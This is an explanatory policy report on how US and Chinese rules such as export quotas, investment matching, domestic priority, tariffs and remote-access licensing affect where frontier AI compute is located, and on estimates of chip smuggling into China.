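# Onshoring mandates and the geographic concentration of frontier AI compute

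## What frontier compute is and where it is now

Frontier compute means the largest concentrations of advanced AI chips, which companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. Most of it is in the United States, and some American rules aim to keep it there. An onshoring mandate is a rule or license condition that requires compute, or money for compute, to go to the country imposing the mandate. Supporters argue that a country can best secure and govern chips on its own soil. Others want the United States and its allies to build compute together and sell it widely, and a third group wants countries to own compute that no foreign government can switch off. All three positions depend on claims about where the chips are today and who can control them.

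### Chips, clusters and how to measure them

An AI chip is a processor specialized for the arithmetic that dominates AI work, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as examples. Epoch AI's public databases are the main open source of data on the subject. AI chips combine dedicated multiplication circuits with very fast memory, and they use short number formats of 16 or 8 bits, which trade precision for speed.

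A cluster is many AI chips networked closely enough to work on one task. Clusters are used for training and inference. In training, the chips process enormous quantities of data to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system. Inference is running the finished model for users. Training has favored large single sites because the chips must constantly exchange results, though Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, think that power shortages may push companies to split a training run across several locations. Inference is easier to spread across sites because each user's request occupies only a small part of a cluster.

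Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) probably accounted for less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Smaller developers and the systems that choose social media posts and advertisements used some of the rest. National totals include all of these chips, so they are only a rough measure of frontier compute.

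AI chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to be useful, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is worth about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures peak arithmetic, but real work also depends on memory and the links between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold over one recent year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Growth in H100-equivalents can therefore understate growth in the work that chips can do for users.

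Developers and the press often give the size of a data center in gigawatts, meaning the electrical power it can draw. One gigawatt would supply about 800,000 American homes, based on the household average that Pilz and colleagues use. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the worldwide draw of AI compute at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state. Gigawatt figures are hard to compare for two reasons. First, some count only the chips, whose rated power is about half of what the site draws once the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling are included, so the same data center can be described as half a gigawatt or one gigawatt. Second, the amount of computing per gigawatt varies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 came to roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 900,000 per gigawatt, while the campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle,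 Indiana, has about 700,000 on 1.1 gigawatts, or about 640,000 per gigawatt. Much of the difference is due to the generation and type of chip.

### Suppliers, owners and users

Concentration can mean that one place makes the chips, one country hosts them, or a few companies own them. Each kind has its own geography, and arguments about onshoring go wrong when they confuse one kind with another.

Manufacturing is the most concentrated part of frontier compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, one company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes the advanced silicon wafers for the leading chips and does the packaging that joins the silicon to its memory. American firms design most of these chips. The supplier is the country whose firms design, make or license the chips, so most of the world's stock has two suppliers, the United States for design and Taiwan for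 manufacturing. Moving data centers to the United States does not reduce the reliance on Taiwan, which critics cite as an argument against onshoring.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Google alone owned about a quarter, around five million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI doesn't use strict legal criteria to assign chips to owners, and a site known by one company's name may belong partly to a property developer or to outside investors through a joint venture, as Meta's planned Hyperion data center will.

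The company using a chip is often not its owner. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they run on. They rent it, mainly from cloud companies, and Epoch counts rented chips as belonging to the owner. Control over what a chip does can therefore pass to another company without the chip moving. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, the data center its competitor xAI had built in Memphis, Tennessee, and part of Colossus 2, the larger site nearby. The user also doesn't have to be in the host country, where the chips are located. Lennart Heim, one of Pilz's co-authors, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that with AI chips "you can dial in remotely", and that a company can build in Malaysia and work from anywhere.

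### How much the United States hosts

In the most recent estimate of national shares, from October 2026, Epoch AI calculates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is rising, and reached 78% of the compute that countries acquired in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the findings. China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18%, because it relies more on slower chips, partly as a result of American export controls.

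The 72% is the share of compute hosted in the United States, and the 71% is the share that the five big American companies own anywhere in the world. Amazon's and Microsoft's data centers in Europe and Asia therefore count only toward the 71%. Colossus counts only toward the 72%, because xAI, now part of SpaceX, is not one of the five.

Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so Epoch uses customs records to trace where they go next and adds an estimate of Chinese production. Older figures, as of March 2025, put the United States at about 75% and China second at about 15%. They come from Pilz and colleagues, who searched company announcements, the Top500 list of supercomputers and other public sources for individual machines. They counted any system on a continuous campus that, when it first ran, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system, and they based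 the national shares on 470 such systems. Federal Reserve staff later added up the reported capacity in the same Epoch collection as it stood in July 2025. The totals in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* work out to about 69% for the United States and 18% for China.

| Estimate | What it counts | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chips traced through customs, plus Chinese production | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
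| Pilz and colleagues | Known AI supercomputers | March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |
| Federal Reserve | Sum of known clusters | July 2025 | about 69% | about 18% |

Pilz and colleagues' dataset includes only machines that someone has published information about, which they estimate make up 10–20% of the capacity that fits their definition. Coverage is uneven. The dataset includes about half of Meta's compute and none of Apple's, and governments publicize their machines more readily than companies do. One newly discovered system can noticeably shift the distribution. China's share in the dataset rose to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then fell, and the researchers cannot tell whether this change was real or an artifact of thin data. They trust the country shares for 2025 because they could check them against other evidence.

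The comparison also depends on the unit. The known American systems had a little under five times the performance of the Chinese ones in 16-bit operations, but nearly eight times in H100-equivalents, which use 8-bit speed where the chip allows it (850,000 against 110,000). The choice of unit may explain some of the difference between the 15% and 10% figures for China's share.

Customs records cover far more chips but give less detail about each one. The trade categories for servers and processors also include goods unrelated to AI. Two countries may classify the same shipment differently. For July 2025, American records under one server category show more than twice the value that Taiwan recorded as exports to the United States, although the totals for three related categories agree within about 3%. Chips also pass through third countries, so the first country to import a chip may not be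 where it ends up. Mexico and Taiwan together account for about half of American trade in AI-related products, according to *Trade in AI-Related Products*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, and Mexico is important for both imports and exports.

Smuggling is the hardest part to measure. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Its median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all Chinese compute. That implies China had about two million in total, or a tenth of the roughly 20 million that chip sellers had delivered worldwide, which fits the 10% share. But the smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, which by the same arithmetic would put China's share anywhere from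 about 8% to 15%. These figures exclude compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI doesn't count it as smuggling, noting that American export rules generally permit such rentals, subject to restrictions on the customer and the use.

Both methods put the American share at around 70 to 80%. The two groups of researchers overlap, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from independent groups, but the methods use different data and would go wrong in different ways. China's share is less certain.

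### Growth and the largest sites

Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. That average includes the rush that followed ChatGPT, when newly added capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Since 2024, newly added capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year, by Epoch AI's count. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of it was less than twelve months old at the end of that year. Some of it was not yet running. Allowing three months for installation, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents delivered were operating.

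One or two years of chip shipments outweigh all earlier ones, which is probably the most important fact about the geography for onshoring policy. A rule can therefore change where most compute is located without moving any existing chips. New shipments could also shrink the American lead. In the Federal Reserve's tally of announced projects, which excludes China, the United States has about 87% of the known capacity due by the end of 2026 but only about 54% by 2030, as very large projects elsewhere come due. Projects are easy to announce, and the 2030 total includes some with no date, so the drop is better evidence of foreign ambition than of where the chips will be.

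The largest AI data centers are more concentrated than the national shares suggest, and all five sites below are in the United States. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single AI data center has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in 2024 with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. New Carlisle took the record in June 2025 with 300,000, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus in Ohio have each held it since. By November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2.

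Sites elsewhere are much smaller. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on its own Ascend chips and has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 has reached the 1.4 million H100-equivalents that xAI was aiming for in May, Horinger has about 100,000, the same as Colossus 1 when it opened two years earlier. The known systems in the European Union totaled only about 50,000 in March 2025, although the true total was probably five to ten times higher. Epoch's July 2026 survey of more than 60 giant sites, running or under construction, included three in China (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). The surveyed sites represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, some 27% of the world's deployed compute. Nobody has publicly mapped the rest in the same detail.

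### Why the address could matter

A chip's location matters even when people can use it from another continent, because many of a government's powers act on places. A court can order a data center's staff to hand over records or shut down a hall, and the local tax office can tax the building, the equipment and the electricity. Inspectors verifying an agreement on AI would have to enter the building, count the machines and read the power meter. Police can seize hardware within their own borders, and an enemy who wants to destroy it needs to know where it is. The host government can do most of this without the owner's consent. But the owner's home government can order the company to cut off a customer, and the supplier's government can refuse to license replacement chips, without sending anyone across a border.

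## The rules that push compute into one country

The export license is the American government's strongest tool for deciding where AI chips go. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, decides which chips need a license and who gets one. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan with American technology can require a license even if it never enters the United States. BIS can therefore attach conditions to the sale of most of the world's advanced chips, and some of those conditions have dictated where buyers must put their other chips or their money.

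Location quotas set the share of a company's chips that must stay in a given country. Under investment matching, a foreign buyer must pay for data centers in the seller's country to get chips for its own. Priority rules require chip sellers to serve domestic customers first. Governments can also tax imported chips while exempting those bound for domestic data centers, speed up permits, or offer public land. Quotas, matching and priority rules are binding because a company that ignores them loses its license or never gets one. Tariff exemptions and fast permits only make it cheaper or faster to build at home. The United States has tried all of these since January 2025, along with a license rule that depends on the buyer's nationality, but several never took effect.

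| Instrument | Example | Force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location quota | AI Diffusion Rule | Binding on companies with universal authorization | Issued January 2025, never enforced, rescinded November 19, 2026 |
| Investment matching | Chip licenses for the United Arab Emirates | Condition of the license | First licenses October 2025 |
| Investment matching | Draft rule of early 2026 | Would have bound buyers of 200,000 chips or more | Withdrawn March 13, 2026 |
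| Domestic priority | Rule on H200 sales to China | Binding on the exporter | In force since January 15, 2026 |
| Domestic priority | GAIN AI Act | Would have bound chip sellers | Left out of the defense bill, December 2025 |
| Tariff with exemption | Section 232 tariff on some AI chips | Binding on importers, data centers exempt | Imposed January 2026 |
| Permits and land | Executive order on data centers | Encourages | Signed July 23, 2025 |
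| License by nationality of buyer | Remote access rule | Binding | In force since November 19, 2026 |

### The quota in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule) on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office. In its summary of the rule, the White House called it "essential that we do not offshore this critical technology". The rule is the only American measure so far to set a minimum share of compute that a company had to keep in the United States.

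The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy essentially none. Most countries were in the middle tier, including Poland and Israel, which resented being there, according to the law firm Steptoe (2025). Each middle-tier country had a national cap of about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, which its government could double by signing a technology agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count against the cap. A trusted company could also apply for a separate allowance in a single country, rising to 320,000 chips in 2027.

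The location quota applied to companies with a wider permission. A company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply to become a universal validated end user, a status that allowed it to build data centers across the middle tier without a new license for each shipment. In exchange it had to meet security standards, report its chips twice a year and accept limits on where it put them. The limits appear in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rule in an online archive of AI laws:

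- No more than 25% of the company's total AI computing power could be outside the United States and the 18 allies, so at least 75% had to be inside.
- No more than 7% could be in any single middle-tier country.
- A company headquartered in the United States could have no more than 50% outside the United States. Companies from allied countries had no such duty to their home country, or to the United States.

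An American company that owned 1,000,000 H100-equivalents would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could put at most 250,000 in middle-tier countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them, so using the full allowance would take at least four countries. That would leave at most 250,000 for allied countries. If it put none in the middle tier, it could place 500,000 in allied countries, and all of those could go to Japan because the rule set no cap for a single ally.

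The limits were percentages of a company's total compute, so they rose as the company grew. A company at its 7% limit in Malaysia could add 7,000 H100-equivalents there only if it added 93,000 somewhere else. For the same reason, the 50% floor would have been easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose the company above has 800,000 of its million H100-equivalents at home and then triples its stock in a year, as the world did in 2025. It needs 1.5 million of its 3 million at home, so only 700,000 of the 2 million it adds, or 35%, have to go to the United States. With about 72% of the world's AI compute already there, the floor probably would not have constrained most American companies for some time. The 7% cap was more likely to constrain them, because a company planning one very large campus in a middle-tier country could not split it among four countries.

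The rule counted chips against the combined quota of the company that owned them and its parents and subsidiaries, so chips that OpenAI or Anthropic rented would have counted against the cloud company's quota. It restricted where companies could train models more tightly than where they could own chips. A company with universal status needed separate permission to train the most advanced closed models outside the United States and the 18 allies, but it could run finished models for users in the middle tier. The White House described the combined effect as "keeping frontier training at home", although "home" here included the allies.

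Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the rule, which industry and several allied governments had protested against. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would publish a formal rescission and a replacement, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The announcement did not repeal the rule, and its text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the announcement itself counted as a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

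The partial repeal also left exporters unsure about older controls that the Diffusion Rule had rewritten, so on May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that a 2023 license requirement still covered Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operate. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as closing a gap that the rollback had opened. BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, which ended the quotas but left the controls' worldwide reach over foreign-made chips in place.

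### Matching investment for chips

The Trump administration replaced the quota with country-by-country negotiations. In May 2025, during a visit by the president, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with room for 5 gigawatts of AI data centers. The Commerce Department (2025) called it the largest outside the United States and said that G42, the UAE's national AI company, would lead a consortium to invest in both countries. The technology publication TechInformed reported that a preliminary deal allowed the UAE to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year through at least 2027, and possibly until 2030.

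The UAE had to invest in the United States to get Nvidia chips. Put simply, it must invest one dollar there for every dollar of compute that Washington licenses for the UAE, but the public accounts are less exact. In May the White House said that the UAE would invest in American data centers at least as large as those it planned at home, as Fast Company Middle East reported. When BIS approved the first licenses in October, worth several billion dollars, The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) described the condition as "a reciprocal amount" of investment, and The Decoder's *USA approves billion-dollar Nvidia AI chip exports* described chip shipments tied to matching Emirati investment. Matching the size of data centers is a different obligation from matching an amount of investment, because a dollar buys different amounts of computing power in Abu Dhabi and Texas,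 and money invested in the United States need not go into data centers.

The headline number is not enough to determine which version applies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) refers to an Emirati commitment to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. The UAE made that general investment pledge before the chip deal, so some of the money might have gone into American data centers anyway.

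BIS issued the October licenses once the UAE had made concrete plans to invest, without waiting for finished buildings, so its leverage over the UAE lies mostly in future licenses. It also approved sales to American buyers first. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) names Oracle among the customers for the first shipments. G42 had to wait until November, when Commerce allowed it and Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each. Both approvals carried security and reporting requirements, as Pietsch reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025).

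Matching is an unusual onshoring mandate because it brings money into the United States while the chips go abroad. If the UAE built all 5 gigawatts and matched them exactly, each country would gain the same amount, which would pull a 72% American share toward 50%. The American share would hold up only if the United States also kept building at its old pace. The condition adds to American compute only to the extent that the matched data centers would not have been built without it.

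In early 2026 Commerce considered making this approach general. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) described a draft that would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. The Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis, who drew on a document that Reuters had seen, gave its thresholds:

- Installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could still need a license. To qualify for an exemption, the exporter would have to monitor the chips and the buyer would have to use software that stopped them from being linked into a cluster.
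- Foreign companies wanting up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their government to the American government.
- Installations of up to 200,000 chips could also involve visits by American export control officials.
- For 200,000 chips or more, officials were considering a requirement that the foreign country invest in American AI data centers or give security guarantees.

The top threshold of 200,000 chips would have applied only to very large projects. Lennart Heim estimated that the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus could power about 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. At that rate, 200,000 of them would need roughly 0.4 gigawatts. The draft would not always have required investment, because a country could apparently have offered security guarantees instead.

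The draft differed most from Biden's Diffusion Rule in its treatment of allies. The Diffusion Rule had exempted 18 of them from most restrictions, while the draft applied worldwide. Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, told Reuters that the draft's breadth raised concerns that the Trump administration wanted leverage over allies more than security. The Commerce Department confirmed that it was debating new rules and described its Gulf agreements as the model for them.

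The draft, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", appeared on February 26, 2026 on the website of the White House office that reviews regulations. Commerce withdrew it on March 13 without giving a reason, Freifeld reported for Reuters. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration. No general regulation therefore requires the matching condition, which remains a term of particular deals.

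### Priority for domestic buyers

A government can also require chipmakers to put domestic buyers ahead of foreign ones. The United States does this for sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, 2026, allows case-by-case review of these sales, which BIS had previously presumed it would refuse. To get a license, an exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or use factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for American users. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers for use in the United States.

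The rule gives priority only to orders from customers in the United States "for end use in the United States", so an American cloud company buying chips for a data center in Malaysia gets no protection from it. The rule's practical effect has been modest. In March 2026 Alper and Nellis reported that American security requirements had held up shipments to China and might lead China to abandon the purchases.

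The GAIN AI Act would have written a similar priority into law. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, proposed requiring chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The Senate included the proposal in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators from the two chambers left it out of the final bill that December. The January 2026 rule gives domestic buyers much of the same protection, but it covers only sales of H200-class chips to China and Macau, and BIS can change it without congressional approval.

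### Tariffs, permits and federal land

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows the president to tax imports that threaten national security. On January 14, 2026, President Trump used it to put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips, including the H200. The proclamation exempted chips imported for American data centers and several other domestic uses. Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to report by July 1, 2026 on the market for data center chips, so that he could decide whether to change the tariff.

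This exemption removes a penalty on building in the United States rather than providing a subsidy. A data center in Norway pays no American tariff on its chips, so without the exemption, a chip tariff would make it more expensive to build in the United States than abroad. The exemption leaves American and foreign sites about where they were. The tariff falls mainly on chips passing through the United States on the way to China, since the BIS rule published a day later requires an American laboratory to test H200-class chips in the United States before export. Together, the two measures act more as a charge on sales to China than as an incentive to build in the United States.

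Federal permitting and land policies encourage companies to build data centers in the United States but do not require it. President Biden signed an order in January 2025 that directed the Defense and Energy departments to find federal sites for large AI data centers. President Trump revoked it on July 23, 2025 and replaced it with an order titled "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure". The new order covers projects that add more than 100 megawatts of electrical load or have at least $500 million in committed investment, and it tells agencies to shorten environmental reviews and offer suitable federal land. The Energy Department had already chosen four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. A federal order cannot make a state approve a power line.

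### The rule of November 2026

The newest rule is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It is an interim final rule, so BIS put it into force on November 19, 2026, before hearing from the public. Comments are open until January 19, 2027. The rule uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the government's term.

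One part requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS says chips sold in these countries are more likely than normal to be diverted to buyers the United States has barred. Malaysia's inclusion fits the mismatch in its server trade records with China. The Commerce secretary can add countries to the list. BIS also warns that it may respond with import restrictions or further license requirements if governments tolerate evasion.

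The license requirement does not apply when the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States, provided that the companies involved file certain reports. Microsoft, for example, would not need a license under this part of the rule to buy chips for a data center in Malaysia, but a Malaysian or Japanese company would.

In 2025, the Diffusion Rule's 7% limit would have stopped a company with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents from putting more than 70,000 of them in Malaysia, whether it was an American company or a Japanese company with universal status. Under the November rule, an American company planning to put 200,000 there can send them all, while a Japanese company must apply for a license. The Diffusion Rule gave American and allied companies similar, limited access to the middle tier. The November rule sets no limit for American companies and doesn't require them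 to keep a minimum amount of compute at home.

The exclusion therefore favors American owners without determining where the chips go. It may draw some American-owned compute out of the United States, because foreign rivals in these five countries have to wait for licenses and their would-be customers may rent from American companies instead. If so, the big American companies would own a larger share of the world's compute, while the share located in the United States would stay flat or fall. This advantage applies only in the five countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also restores older license requirements for other groups of countries, including the Gulf states. The exclusion for American buyers does not extend to those groups.

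The other main part of the rule deals with remote access. Before this rule, American export law controlled where a chip went and largely ignored who used it over a network. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent the same chip in Malaysia.

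An exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries, including China, are under such an embargo (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the government's measure of a chip's speed. The Diffusion Rule equated 790,000,000 units with about 50,000 advanced chips, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, less than 1% of what Colossus 1 had when it opened. Splitting the work among several buildings does not avoid the limit if they are linked and run as one system.

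The duty continues after the sale, so if a data center later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a license. Data centers that were already doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue, or they risk losing access to future chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which pick posts and products for users of social media and online shops. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the purpose as stopping companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries, and bringing compute home is not among the stated aims.

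The control may still affect where compute is located. It applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so on its face it does not cover chips that stay in the United States. A Chinese company renting 5,000 H100s would face the new license requirement in Malaysia or Norway but not in Ohio. Other controls or the companies' own caution might still prevent the Ohio rental.

### China's rules on domestic chips

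China also steers its data centers, but its rules concern who supplies the chips. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities had told new data centers with any state funding to use only domestically made AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The Financial Times reported the same month that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centers that ran on Chinese chips.

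The difference follows from what each country lacks. Most of the compute that Chinese companies own is already in China, so Beijing gains little by ordering them to build at home. China depends on American chip designs and Taiwanese factories, and its ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centers guarantees customers for Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, though their chips are slower for now. Private Chinese companies that want American chips can still try to import H200s under the January rule or rent compute abroad, but since November 19 the data centers that rent to them have needed a license above about 760 H100s.

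## The case for building at home

The Biden administration designed the Diffusion Rule to keep the United States ahead in AI and to stop rivals from using American technology against it. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that powerful AI in the wrong hands could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, mount cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. The text of the rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cites a 2018 law under which national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science and technology. The administration also wanted American chips and cloud services to spread, so that "the world's AI runs on American rails", and for most purposes it treated 18 allies like the United States itself. Some members of Congress are stricter and want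 buyers on American soil served first. Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act was the main attempt to write that into law.

### From computing power to location

The argument begins with the claim that compute decides who leads in AI, because more chips let a developer run more experiments, train larger models and serve more users. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says that "in the end, it all comes down to compute". The policy institute RAND made a similar point in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), when Chinese models began to score nearly as well as American ones on standard tests. It argued that the scores were the wrong thing to watch because the United States still owned far more chips, and better ones.

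A newer version of the claim concerns AI that helps build the next generation of AI. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, attributes it to the AI developer Anthropic and many China hawks. They think the United States has a short time to use its lead in compute, and that it can slow its own AI development for safety only if China slows too.

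Chips abroad can end up serving rivals. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, criticized the Diffusion Rule but set out the reasoning behind it. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that cloud companies build where power is cheap and permits are easy to get, and that the governments of those places may not share American priorities. Each new site abroad adds a place from which chips can be diverted. A host government could also seize the chips, or the operator could rent them to a rival. In 2025 Malaysia's government looked into a report that Chinese engineers had flown in with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the results home, according to Fortune (2025).

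Chips in the United States are under one legal system, so American courts, police and inspectors can reach them without another government's permission. The same armed forces defend all of them, and the same agencies can help guard the AI models against theft.

The economic part of the case has the least evidence. Data centers do bring construction work and property taxes to the places where they are built, but the White House document refers to economic strength without giving any figures for jobs or tax revenue. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) argues the opposite, that strong sales abroad pay for investment and jobs at home. Legislators who want domestic buyers served first also argue that when factories cannot fill every order, a chip sold abroad makes an American customer wait. That can happen with particular products, but the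 United States acquired 78% of the compute that countries added in the first half of 2026, so foreign buyers do not seem to be crowding out American ones on any large scale.

### How much compute has been smuggled

The claim about diversion is the easiest to test. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the evidence behind the smuggling estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The median, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's compute but about a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute.

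Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. The first tracks chips as they leave legitimate channels. The researchers added up public allegations from indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They then lowered the total to account for claims that might be false or shipments that might never have reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median estimate was about 530,000.

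The second method starts from the gray market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Reporters had counted sellers and learned the size of some of their orders. Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, most handling 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave a median estimate of about 700,000 chips. The published estimate is a weighted average of the two results, with more weight on the first.

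Averaging also narrows the range, which is justified only if the two methods don't err in the same direction. Two other groups reached broadly similar figures, but their estimates aren't independent checks. Epoch AI borrowed much of its gray-market model from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk built its estimate on the same work.

Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged total. In the larger one, American prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro Computer with a scheme to send $2.5 billion in servers to China through a front company. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of that to China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and Epoch AI's model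 allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies on November 23, 2026, and House Democrats are seeking records on how officials handled the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

Trade records offer a separate check because the exporting and importing countries should both record a shipment. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.2 billion more in servers arriving from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded leaving for China. Smugglers have reason to mislabel shipments leaving Malaysia but much less reason to hide them from Chinese customs, so Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of it may come from differences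 in how the two countries classify servers, and some of the servers may also appear in the criminal cases, so the figure cannot simply be added to Epoch AI's total. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit trade, found a consistent pattern of diversion in six months of government records and thinks its count is almost certainly too low.

Chips are diverted to China in quantities that matter there, but the evidence supports checking who buys the chips better than it supports onshoring. None of the diversion cases in Epoch AI's table involves any of the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute and that a location quota would mainly bind. The front company in the Super Micro case couldn't have stored or run the servers it bought, so those chips were probably never part of a working foreign data center. Requiring licenses for sales to little-known buyers in Southeast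 Asia would have made that scheme harder, while keeping Microsoft's chips in Ohio instead of Norway would not have affected it.

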